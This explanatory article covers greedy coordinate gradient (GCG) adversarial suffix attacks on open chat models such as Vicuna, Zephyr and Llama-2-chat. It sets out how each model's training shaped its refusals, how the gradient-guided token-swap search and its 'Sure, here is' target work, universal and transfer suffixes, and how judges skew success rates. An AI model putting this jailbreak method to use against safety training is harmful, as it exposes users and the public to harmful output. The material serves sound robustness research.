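# Adversarial suffix attacks on fine-tuned and preference-trained open chat models: Vicuna, Zephyr and Llama-2-chat

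## How the compared chat models were trained

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) that an attacker finds by automatic search and adds to the end of a harmful request to make a chat model answer when it would otherwise refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested one such search on three open chat models of about seven billion parameters each. The search succeeded on roughly 90% of 200 harmful requests for both Vicuna and Zephyr, and on roughly 35% for Llama-2-chat.

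The three models are open, meaning that anyone can download their weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. This makes them convenient targets for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search method that finds the suffixes, because it needs those weights. All three models date from 2023, and current systems are far more capable.

The models' results may differ because of how each model was made. The models differ in training method, in how much of their training data taught refusal, in the pretrained model each one started from, and in the stronger chat model, if any, whose answers it copied. These differences overlap a good deal, so a label such as "RLHF-trained" can hide the one that matters.

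### From raw text to a chat model

Every model here began as a base model, a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token until it continues text fluently. This stage, called pretraining, uses most of the computing power. LMSYS, a group drawn from UC Berkeley and four other universities, announced its model in *Vicuna* (2023). The announcement reports that pretraining the 7B version of LLaMA (Meta's first open base model, later known as Llama 1) took 82,000 GPU-hours. LMSYS's further training of the same model cost about $140. A base model makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, as a web page might, and nothing in its training objective favours declining a harmful question.

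Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to converse. The developer collects example conversations and adjusts the weights to make each token of the example answers more probable, given the text before it. LMSYS, for instance, computed the training error only on the chatbot's side of each conversation. Refusals are learned in the same way as any other answer, so an SFT model generally refuses to the extent that its examples contain refusals of similar requests.

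People can write the example answers, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is distillation, in which another chat model, called the teacher and usually stronger, supplies them. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version: the teacher answers a seed prompt, then produces a refined prompt based on that answer, and the developer trains the student model on the resulting pairs. The student receives only text from the teacher, but this is enough to pass on some of the teacher's habits, including refusal. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), a study of 13 open models, classes Vicuna and another model, Koala, as imitation models, and cites earlier work which found that a student can inherit refusals from its teacher's responses.

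Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict them, so that it can score any answer. Over many rounds, the chat model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

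Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and needs no new answers during training. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the SFT model as a reference. For each labelled pair, the training program computes how probable the preferred and rejected answers are under both the frozen copy and the model in training. It then changes the weights to make the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the frozen copy. Training is fast because the pairs are a fixed dataset, and Tunstall and colleagues' runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Preference training does seem to need SFT first, though. When the same team applied DPO directly to a base model, the model learned nothing from the comparisons and performed terribly.

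Either human annotators or a strong chat model can make the preference comparisons. When a chat model makes them, the preference stage is itself a kind of distillation.

RLHF and DPO are not defined in terms of harm. Preference training strengthens compliance if the labels favour the more detailed of two answers to a dangerous question, and strengthens refusal if they favour the refusal. We can therefore predict little about what a model will decline from the fact that its developer used RLHF.

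### Vicuna

LMSYS built the first Vicuna in March 2023 from LLaMA and about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT.com, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. LMSYS converted the web pages back into plain markup, filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality samples, and split long conversations to fit the model's context length. It then trained the model with SFT and no preference stage. Real users, rather than a teacher model, wrote the prompts, and the answers came from whichever OpenAI model each user was chatting with, including GPT-4 according to Mazeika and colleagues.

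LMSYS acknowledged that it had not sufficiently optimized Vicuna for safety. Its online demo passed user inputs through OpenAI's moderation filter, but anyone who downloaded Vicuna got the model without that filter. Vicuna still refuses many harmful requests. The most likely source of this behavior is ChatGPT's refusals in the shared conversations used for training. It is hard to establish how many there were, because LMSYS said at launch that it had no plan to release the dataset. Filtering inappropriate samples out of the training data may also have removed some refusals along with the requests that prompted them.

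Vicuna's base model changed between releases. Versions up to v1.3 were fine-tuned from Llama 1, and LMSYS reports about 70,000 training conversations for both the original and v1.1. The model card for LMSYS's *vicuna 7b v1.5* (August 2023) lists Llama 2 as the base and about 125,000 conversations as the training data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that documents Vicuna's training, gives the same figure for the ShareGPT set after cleaning.

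Any attack on Vicuna before August 2023 targeted a descendant of Llama 1. Mazeika and colleagues used Vicuna v1.5, which started from the same pretrained family as Llama-2-chat, so differences between the two models' attack results must come mostly from what happened after pretraining.

### Llama-2-chat

Meta's Llama-2-chat, which comes in 7B, 13B and 70B versions, took much longer and cost much more to train. Meta trained its own base model, Llama 2, with SFT and then with RLHF on comparisons from human annotators. Tunstall and colleagues cite the model as an example of how enormously expensive human feedback can be at scale. Unlike Vicuna, whose teacher was ChatGPT, Llama-2-chat had no outside chat model as a teacher.

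Llama-2-chat's training targeted safety directly. Mazeika and colleagues report multiple rounds of manual red teaming, in which people write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and the developer trains the model against what they find. They call the resulting model adversarially trained, a loose use of a term that more often refers to training on attack prompts that a program searches for during training. Nothing in their description suggests that the human-written prompts resembled the strings GCG produces, which usually look like gibberish. The model's relative resistance to suffixes may therefore be a side effect of training against a different kind of prompt, or it may have another cause.

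### Zephyr 7B beta

Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face wanted to build a small chat model entirely through distillation, including the preference stage. They started with Mistral AI's open base model, Mistral 7B, which they considered the best of its size at the time.

For supervised fine-tuning, the Zephyr team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. They first trained on the whole set, but the resulting model tended to preface its answers with disclaimers about lacking personal experience, even when asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected capitalization errors in the data and filtered it for helpfulness, which left about 200,000 dialogues.

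Zephyr's DPO training used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a variety of models and GPT-4 scores for every answer. For each prompt, the answer with the highest mean score was paired as the preferred answer with a rejected one chosen at random from the other three. The final model was trained on the SFT data for one pass and then on the DPO data for three.

Zephyr was trained to be helpful, and the training succeeded at that. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 marks out of ten, while the 70B version of Llama-2-chat, a model ten times its size, scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues write that they did not consider whether Zephyr produces harmful outputs or illegal advice, and they leave that question to future research.

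Hugging Face's model card, *zephyr-7b-beta*, reports that "removing the in-built alignment of these datasets" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful. The developers warn that the model is therefore likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so. So the data originally contained the teacher's caution, and Hugging Face removed at least part of it. Neither document gives the number of refusals among the deleted dialogues, and the cut from 1.47 million to 200,000 surely removed many harmless ones too. But the finished model's behavior fits the warning. With no suffix, it carries out 83% of Mazeika and colleagues' 200 requests, against 21.5% for Vicuna 7B.

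The preference stage is unlikely to have restored any caution, because UltraFeedback scores answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not harmlessness. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 analysis, re-scored 500 random pairs from the dataset with three independent reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the original choice between preferred and rejected answer 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. The third, trained on a different dataset to rate safety, matched it only 45.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

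This figure suggests that DPO on these labels gave Zephyr no consistent push towards the safer answer. It is not evidence that UltraFeedback teaches harm, because it is close to half and comes from a single safety scorer, and many random pairs presumably concern subjects where safety hardly arises.

### Distilled models and preference-trained models

Tunstall and colleagues label Vicuna as distilled SFT and Llama-2-chat as RLHF. Zephyr is as distilled as Vicuna, since its SFT answers came from one OpenAI model and its preference labels from another, but it also went through a full preference stage. It is one of the easiest targets in Mazeika and colleagues' comparison, so the attack results do not divide simply into vulnerable distilled models and resistant preference-trained ones.

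Even when Vicuna and Llama-2-chat share a base model, their training differs in several ways. Vicuna was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users posted to ShareGPT. It had no preference training, and its safety training was at best whatever refusals those conversations contained. Llama-2-chat did not learn from another company's chatbot, and it had both preference training and a dedicated safety programme. A difference in outcome between them could come from any of these factors, or from several at once.

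Meade and colleagues classify their models more carefully, as either "Aligned by Preference Optimization" or "Aligned by Fine-Tuning". A model belongs to the first group only if its developers used RLHF or DPO to train it for safety. The Llama-2-chat, Google Gemma and Starling families meet this condition. The grouping is sensible for a study of safety-trained models, but it combines the training method with its purpose. If the models in the first group prove harder to attack, we can't tell whether the cause is training on comparisons or the harmful requests and refusals those comparisons contained. A model with preference training but no safety aim, such as Zephyr, would help separate the two, but Zephyr is not among their 13 models.

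### The other models in the comparison

Other chat models of the same generation combine these training methods differently, which makes them useful as checks. Mazeika and colleagues briefly describe how each was trained.

Koala, in 7B and 13B versions, was like Vicuna fine-tuned from Llama 1 on data that came partly from ShareGPT. Unlike Vicuna's developers, Koala's deliberately included adversarial prompts, taken from ShareGPT and from Anthropic's HH dataset of human-labelled dialogues, to make the model safer. Koala's training therefore combined SFT with safety data but included no preference training.

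Orca 2, in the same two sizes, is a fine-tuned Llama 2. Its developers did not explicitly consider safety during fine-tuning. They did test the finished models for harmful and copyrighted output, and found them less robust than Llama-2-chat but still reasonably well behaved.

Mistral 7B Instruct is Mistral AI's own chat version of Mistral 7B, the base model for Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues tested version 0.2 and report that it had no specific safety measures but still refuses direct requests for egregious things. The source of those refusals is unclear, as is the training method. For version 0.1, Tunstall and colleagues leave the method blank in one table and list it as distilled SFT in another.

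Baichuan 2, by contrast, had safety measures at several stages of its development. Its developer, the Chinese company Baichuan, filtered the pretraining data, carried out red teaming, and ran reinforcement learning with a reward model for harmlessness. As described, this is the closest match to Llama-2-chat's training.

OpenChat 3.5's developers fine-tuned it on data of mixed quality, using information about the quality of each part, and took no specific safety measures. Starling 7B is OpenChat 3.5 after a round of RLHF with a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the two models are roughly a before-and-after pair.

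Mazeika and colleagues also write that OpenChat 3.5 descends from Llama 2, but this is doubtful. A pretrained model's weights are tied to its own list of tokens, so developers who fine-tune a model nearly always keep its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. If OpenChat came from Llama 2 and Starling from OpenChat, Starling should use Llama 2's tokenizer, but Meade and colleagues mention in passing that it does not.

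At least one of the two links is therefore probably wrong, more likely the Llama 2 link. A Mistral 7B base would fit the facts, though a remark about a tokenizer doesn't prove it. Until the base is confirmed, OpenChat and Starling aren't sound evidence of how a Llama 2 base affects a model's robustness.

In the table, "not stated" marks a point that Mazeika and colleagues' notes leave open.

| Model | Base model | Teacher | Training stages | Safety data |
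|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, up to v1.3 | Llama 1 | ChatGPT, through shared conversations | SFT | None added; any refusals in ChatGPT's answers |
| Vicuna v1.5 | Llama 2 | ChatGPT, through shared conversations | SFT | None added; any refusals in ChatGPT's answers |
| Llama-2-chat | Llama 2 | No outside teacher | SFT, then RLHF | Dedicated safety training with manual red teaming |
| Zephyr 7B beta | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5-turbo for answers, GPT-4 for preference scores | SFT, then DPO | None; developers removed "in-built alignment" from the data |
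| OpenChat 3.5 | Llama 2 according to Mazeika and colleagues; doubtful | Not stated | Fine-tuning on mixed-quality data | No specific measures |
| Starling 7B | OpenChat 3.5, itself a chat model | Not stated | OpenChat's fine-tuning, then RLHF | Reward model covers harmlessness |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan's own | Not stated | Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning | Filtered pretraining data, red teaming, harmlessness reward model |
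| Koala | Llama 1 | ChatGPT, at least in part | SFT | Adversarial prompts from ShareGPT and Anthropic HH |
| Orca 2 | Llama 2 | Not stated | Fine-tuning | Not explicitly considered |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Mistral 7B | Not stated | Not stated | No specific measures |

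## How greedy coordinate gradient finds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in July 2023, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and tested it on the 7B versions of Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. Vicuna was still built on Llama 1 at the time. Stronger searches have appeared since, but GCG remains the usual reference point, and *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a representative token-level attack.

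### The request, the suffix and the target string

The chat software puts each user message into a template before the model receives it. Any developer instructions come before the message, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn comes after it. The attacker controls only the message. In GCG, the message consists of a fixed harmful request followed by the suffix, which the search changes. The suffix starts as arbitrary filler of a set length, which was 20 tokens in the published tests.

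The chat template makes the attacker's job harder. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that some earlier methods let the attacker choose the tokens immediately before the model's output. In a chat, the template always puts a marker between the attacker's text and the output.

The search also needs a score to compare suffixes. Carlini and colleagues chose a short harmful opening and used the probability the model assigned to it as the score. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas checking whether the model gives a harmful answer would mean generating a full answer for every suffix and recognizing many possible harmful answers. The method works because a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it.

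Zou and colleagues' target string, the opening they want the model to produce, is an agreement such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The restatement is meant to keep the reply on topic. If the target were "Sure" alone, the search might find a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, and the reply would still match the target.

The model assigns a probability to each target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. Multiplied together, these give the probability that the model writes the whole target string. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product. For a prompt x and a target string of H tokens y₁ to y_H:

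loss(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to write the target, and each halving of that probability adds about 0.69, using natural logarithms. The search tries to lower the loss by changing the suffix, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending against suffix attacks, calls this kind of loss a differentiable proxy for the attacker's real aim. Differentiable means that a program can compute how a tiny change in the input would affect the loss.

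### How safety training raises the loss

Suppose a target string has four tokens, and a model with little safety training gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The product is about 0.13, so the model would write the target roughly one time in eight without a suffix. The loss is about 2.0.

Now suppose that safety training cuts the first probability to 0.0001 and leaves the other three unchanged. This is plausible, since a model that has already written "Sure" is likely to continue the sentence. The model would then write the target about one time in 15,000, and the loss would be about 9.6, of which the first token contributes 9.2.

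The search has to lower the loss by the extra 7.6, which means making the first token 2,000 times as likely. If a typical step lowered the loss by 0.05, this would take about 150 extra steps, out of the 500 that Zou and colleagues allowed. These numbers are invented, and real searches don't progress at a steady rate, but the example illustrates how the same attack can succeed on one model and run out of steps on another, even though a working suffix exists for both.

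The difficulty depends on more than the starting loss, because training may also change how much each swap moves the loss. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studied defences on the deliberately simple task of stopping a model from writing the word "purple", and found that GCG became harder to optimize as the models were fine-tuned and adversarially trained. A higher starting loss, smaller improvements per step, or both could explain this result.

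### Why the search swaps whole tokens

An attacker can alter an image by making each pixel very slightly lighter or darker, using the gradient to find the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Text can't be changed gradually in this way, because each position in the suffix must hold a whole token.

The model's first layer converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the model's output varies smoothly with those numbers. An attacker with the weights could therefore skip the tokens and adjust the embeddings directly, producing a soft prompt. Zou and colleagues found this relatively easy. But the adjusted embeddings usually match no real token, and a public chat interface accepts only text. Rounding them to the nearest tokens doesn't solve this. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which rounding badly damaged a well-trained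 soft prompt.

GCG uses the gradient differently, with a technique from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which fooled a classifier of news stories by changing single characters. The technique represents each position as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token currently in that position is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing token a with token b means lowering a's entry from 1 to 0 and raising b's from 0 to 1.

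Real text never has an entry of 0.01, but the model's equations still work with one, so a program can compute g, the rate at which the loss would change if an entry grew slightly. The estimated effect on the loss of replacing token a with token b is g for token b minus g for token a. Token a is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the ranking there depends only on g for token b, and the tokens with the most negative g look the most promising. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give these estimates for every possible swap at every position.

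The gradient only estimates how much each token swap would change the loss. It describes the effect of a very small change, while a real swap replaces a whole token, so a swap predicted to lower the loss sharply can raise it instead. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of swaps, then runs the model on actual candidates to find their exact losses.

### One step of the search, and its cost

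In the published setup, the program begins each step by computing the gradient at all 20 suffix positions. It uses the gradient to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. It then draws 512 of these swaps at random and computes the exact loss for each resulting suffix. The next step starts from the suffix with the lowest loss.

In the name "greedy coordinate gradient", a coordinate is one position in the suffix, the gradient gives the shortlist of swaps, and the search is greedy because it takes the best swap it finds at each step without planning ahead. As written, the algorithm keeps the best of the 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

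Testing every swap exactly would take too much computation. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. GCG tests 512 of them exactly at each step, which is fewer than one in a thousand. Over 500 steps, that still adds up to 256,000 exact tests for one suffix on one model.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate that a version of GCG that attacks two models needs 513,000 model evaluations. This matches 500 steps with 513 evaluations per step on each model, presumably the 512 tests and one gradient computation. They estimate that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models, which can need only one to five gradient computations. This also matters for defence, because adversarial training in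 the strict sense requires many such searches.

### Suffixes for one request, many requests or several models

The simplest use of GCG finds a separate suffix for each request. Zou and colleagues ran it this way on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, their own benchmark. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. Deciding this sometimes took human judgment. GCG succeeded on 99% of the requests with Vicuna and 56% with Llama-2-chat.

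A universal suffix is a single string meant to work on many requests. To find one, the search adds up the losses and gradients over several requests, each with its own target string, and looks for swaps that lower the total. It starts with one request and adds the next only once the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimizing for all the requests from the start. They used 25 requests, then tested the finished suffix on 100 others.

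On Vicuna, the universal suffix succeeded on 98% of the new requests. On Llama-2-chat, it succeeded on 88% of the 25 training requests and 84% of the new ones, while suffixes optimized for individual requests succeeded on only 56%. This is odd, since a suffix that works on all requests ought to be harder to find than one that works on a single request.

If the two sets of 100 requests were about equally difficult, a working 20-token suffix existed for at least 84% of the single requests, and the search missed many of them. So the 56% measures how often this search succeeded within 500 steps, and it understates how often Llama-2-chat could be made to comply. One likely explanation for the gap is that each single-request search has to overcome the model's refusal from scratch, whereas a universal search can build on what already works. The 84% could also be partly luck, because it comes from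 one suffix and a second run might have scored much lower.

GCG suffixes vary widely in how many requests they work on. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for Google's small chat model Gemma2-2B-it, each optimized on one request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. A suffix may therefore be fairly universal even if it wasn't optimized to be.

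A transfer attack uses a suffix on a model that wasn't used to find it, so it can target a commercial chatbot whose weights are secret. To make transfer more likely, the search adds up the losses over several open models as well as several requests. The gradients are easy to combine if the models share a tokenizer, because each entry in a one-hot vector then stands for the same token in every model. Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another family of chat models built on Llama 1.

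Zou and colleagues tested the suffixes on 388 other requests, using commercial models from 2023. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests when asked directly, 34.3% with the better of the two suffixes found using Vicuna, and 47.4% with the suffix found using both Vicuna and Guanaco. For GPT-4 the figures were 8.0%, 34.5% and 29.1%, so adding models to the search didn't always help. Claude 2 almost never complied. They also report 86.6% for GPT-3.5, but this counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked on it, so it isn't comparable to the scores for a single suffix.

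Transfer to open models was just as uneven in Jain and colleagues' tests. They optimized suffixes on Vicuna 7B v1.1 and Guanaco 7B, where the attack succeeded 79% and 96% of the time. On models not used in the optimization, the success rate was 70% for Falcon-7B-Instruct, 12% for MPT-7B-Chat and 4% for ChatGLM-6B.

A longer search can reduce a suffix's success against other models. In one four-model run by Zou and colleagues, this success rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the four source models levelled off. They interpreted this as a sign that the later swaps overfit to peculiarities of the source models. A low transfer score may therefore reflect a poor match between models as much as robustness in the attacked model. White-box scores avoid this problem because the search runs on the attacked model itself.

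### GCG and the earlier optimizers

Very little in GCG was new in 2023. Zou and colleagues compared it with three older methods that handle discrete tokens in different ways.

The method most similar to GCG is AutoPrompt, which Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built to find out what language models know, for instance by searching for words that get a model to complete a fact correctly. Like GCG, AutoPrompt uses the gradient to shortlist candidate swaps and then tests them exactly. But it picks one position first and considers swaps only there, whereas GCG compares swaps at all 20 positions in every step.

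PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, keeps a set of continuous embeddings. At each step it finds the real tokens nearest to them, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the continuous embeddings. At the end it outputs the nearest real tokens. Its main use was finding text prompts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which gives each position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and feeds the model a blend of embeddings. After gradient descent has adjusted the probabilities, the program samples tokens from them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some samples may fail even when the optimization succeeds, because it uses a smooth approximation of the real objective.

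In Zou and colleagues' tests, all four methods optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps. AutoPrompt and GCG tested the same number of candidates per step, while PEZ and GBDA ran from 16 random starting points and kept the best result. Some tests used harmful requests. Others required the model to output a specific harmful string, 16 tokens long on average, and the optimized tokens made up the entire user message. The table gives success rates in percent, with universal suffixes scored on the 100 new requests.

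| Method | Vicuna, exact string | Vicuna, single request | Vicuna, universal suffix | Llama-2-chat, exact string | Llama-2-chat, single request | Llama-2-chat, universal suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 98 | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 98 | 57 | 56 | 84 |

AutoPrompt and GCG perform almost equally well on single requests to Vicuna, scoring 95% and 99%. On Llama-2-chat they scored 45% and 56%, a modest gap of 11 requests out of 100 that might shrink in a rerun. The results for producing exact strings are firmer evidence that GCG is the better search. On Llama-2-chat, GCG scored 57% and AutoPrompt 3%, though the paper's text gives GCG's score as 55% in one place.

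The two methods also differ on Vicuna when the target is an exact string, with success rates of 88% and 25%. The weaker search was good enough to get Vicuna to agree to harmful requests because that goal was easy. Choosing among all 20 positions helps when the goal is hard, either because the attacker demands an exact text or because the model resists.

The final losses in the exact-string searches fit the toy example, since they were higher on Llama-2-chat than on Vicuna for every method: 5.0 against 2.9 for GBDA, 4.5 against 2.3 for PEZ, 0.9 against 0.5 for AutoPrompt, and 0.3 against 0.1 for GCG. But most of these strings were things a safety-trained model should never write, so the losses don't measure how unlikely an opening such as "Sure, here is" was in each model.

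Both models look safe when attacked with PEZ or GBDA. With GBDA, Vicuna complies with 4% of single requests and Llama-2-chat with none. Someone with only these results might conclude that the two models were about equally robust.

A month before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues tested GBDA and ARCA, which swaps tokens as GCG does, on three models including Vicuna. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens to make the model produce one to three toxic tokens. On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded at best 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. ARCA reached 84% on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training.

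Carlini and colleagues constructed cases in which a successful input was guaranteed to exist, and found that the best available attacks still failed to find it. They therefore argued that a failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, and did not conclude that Vicuna was robust. They conjectured that better searches would break text models. GCG's 99% success rate on Vicuna soon supported this conjecture, although the two tests used different tasks.

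### When a low loss doesn't mean success

GCG optimizes the opening of an answer, so the search can meet its objective even if the model then refuses and the attacker gets nothing useful. Ben-Tov and colleagues found enough attacks in which the model first agrees and then refuses that they put them in a separate category. In their example, the answer begins "Sure, I'll help you" and continues with "I cannot."

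The loss can also be low while the model refuses from the first word. For the four-token target, one suffix might give the tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, for a loss of about 1.2. Another might give 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, for a loss of about 1.6. GCG selects the first suffix because its loss is lower. But if the model always writes its most probable token, and "Sorry" has most of the remaining 0.7 probability for the first token, the first suffix produces a refusal and the second produces the target string. *AmpleGCG* (2024) reports this pattern on Llama-2-chat 7B, where some suffixes with a low total loss failed because the first target token was still unlikely.

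Conversely, a model may comply in words quite different from the target string, which leaves the loss high even though the attack has worked. So the loss can guide the search, but a person or a program still has to judge the answers.

A simple way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to look for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without one as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a stricter one, in which GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful. For GCG on AdvBench requests, phrase matching gave a success rate of 93.3% on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and GPT-4o gave 62.6%. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. The gap of roughly 30 points in each case came from answers that contained no refusal phrase but that GPT-4o did not classify as harmful.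 Both models are very small, and some of those answers may have been incoherent.

With GPT-4o as judge, the success rate on OpenAI's much larger open model GPT-OSS-20B was only 4.0%. Tan and colleagues infer that larger models resist GCG better. Their evidence is thin, because the three models come from different developers and differ in training as well as size. They also tested only 100 candidates per step for 200 steps. This total of 20,000 exact tests per run is less than a tenth of what Zou and colleagues used, so a longer search might well have found suffixes that this one missed.

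## How large the measured gaps are

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful requests that the attacked model carries out. To measure it, a researcher adds a suffix to each request, puts the result into the model's chat template, and lets the model generate an answer of a set length. A judge, either a person or a program, then marks each answer as a success or a failure.

Each of these steps can change the result, and researchers carry them out differently. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine evaluation setups in earlier work on automatic attacks. Two papers can therefore report very different rates for the same model and attack without either being mistaken.

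### How the judge affects the rate

Matching refusal phrases takes the least compute of any method, but it errs in both directions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a typical list of 37 phrases, including "never" and "is not". With this list, a fully compliant answer counts as a refusal if it contains "never", and gibberish counts as a success if it contains none of the phrases.

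Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on about 600 answers. They also built three sets of answers that are hard to judge. In the first, the model refuses at first but then carries out the request, which should count as a successful attack. The second contains harmless text on another subject, and the third contains harmful answers to a different request. Both should count as failed attacks. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

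| Judge | Agreement with people on standard requests | Refusal, then compliance | Harmless, unrelated text | Harmful answer to another request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 71.1 | 45.2 | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| Llama Guard | 68.4 | 50.8 | 99.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| HarmBench classifier | 94.5 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 93.4 |

Phrase matching did worst on harmless, unrelated text, marking most of it as successful attacks. This is a serious weakness in a test of suffixes, because a gibberish suffix can easily make a model go off topic. But Llama Guard, Meta's trained safety classifier, agreed with people slightly less often than phrase matching did.

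Mazeika and colleagues made the HarmBench classifier by fine-tuning Llama-2-chat 13B to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. In each of 15 rounds, they collected 10,000 to 15,000 answers from a range of chat models, found the ones where the classifier disagreed with GPT-4, and retrained it with these cases added. They wanted a judge that wouldn't change, because a company can alter or withdraw a commercial model at any time.

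The classifier counts an answer as a success if it clearly attempts the requested task. Buggy code and harmful answers with warnings count, but an answer that only discusses the subject does not. This rule is meant to separate compliance from ability, which matters here because a 7B model from 2023 may attempt a difficult task and do it badly.

Wan and colleagues examined how much the choice of judge matters. They reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models, of which 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. They then ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-chat and the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using all 520 requests in AdvBench, and gave all 1,040 answers to each of eight judges.

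All eight judges agreed on 928 of the answers. They disagreed on the other 112, which included most of the answers that a human annotator had labelled as successes (39 of 48). The ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. For one judge, which scored harm from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

Which model appeared weaker depended on the judge. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. Wan and colleagues traced the disagreement to errors in judging Llama-3's responses. The HarmBench classifier missed many answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news, and OpenAI's service flagged many refusals as harmful, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.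 The human labels are only a reference point, because one person wrote the criterion and applied it.

These rates are far below the other GCG results for Llama-2-chat because Wan and colleagues ran a much shorter search. They ran 100 steps with 64 candidates each, testing about a fortieth as many candidates in total as Zou and colleagues' setup. Their figures are evidence about judges, but only weak evidence of how robust Llama-2-chat is.

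Wan and colleagues also tested a second attack, which alters the model's internal activity to suppress refusal. On Llama-2-chat, its measured success rate ranged from 66.2% to 91.5% depending on which judge scored the same answers, a spread of 25 points. Under every judge, though, its rate was at least 58 points higher than GCG's. The choice of judge alone could therefore explain a five-point difference between two models, but is unlikely to explain a difference of 50 points or more.

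### Answer length, system prompt and chat template

Mazeika and colleagues report that, with phrase matching, the number of tokens the model generates can change the ASR by up to 30 percentage points. The measured rate falls as answers get longer, because a short limit may cut off an answer before a late refusal, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one of the listed phrases. HarmBench sets the limit at 512 tokens for every model, which is long enough for the rate to settle.

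The system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the conversation, may also affect the measured gap. Vicuna's default describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and doesn't mention harm. If a researcher tests one model with a safety instruction and another without, part of the gap may come from the instruction.

Small errors in the chat template can matter even more. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that a small change to the template raised the rate of harmful answers from 3% to 100% for Vicuna 7B v1.5 but left it at 0% for Llama-2-chat 7B. They identified harmful answers by phrase matching, which was right for 74 of the 80 outputs they checked by hand.

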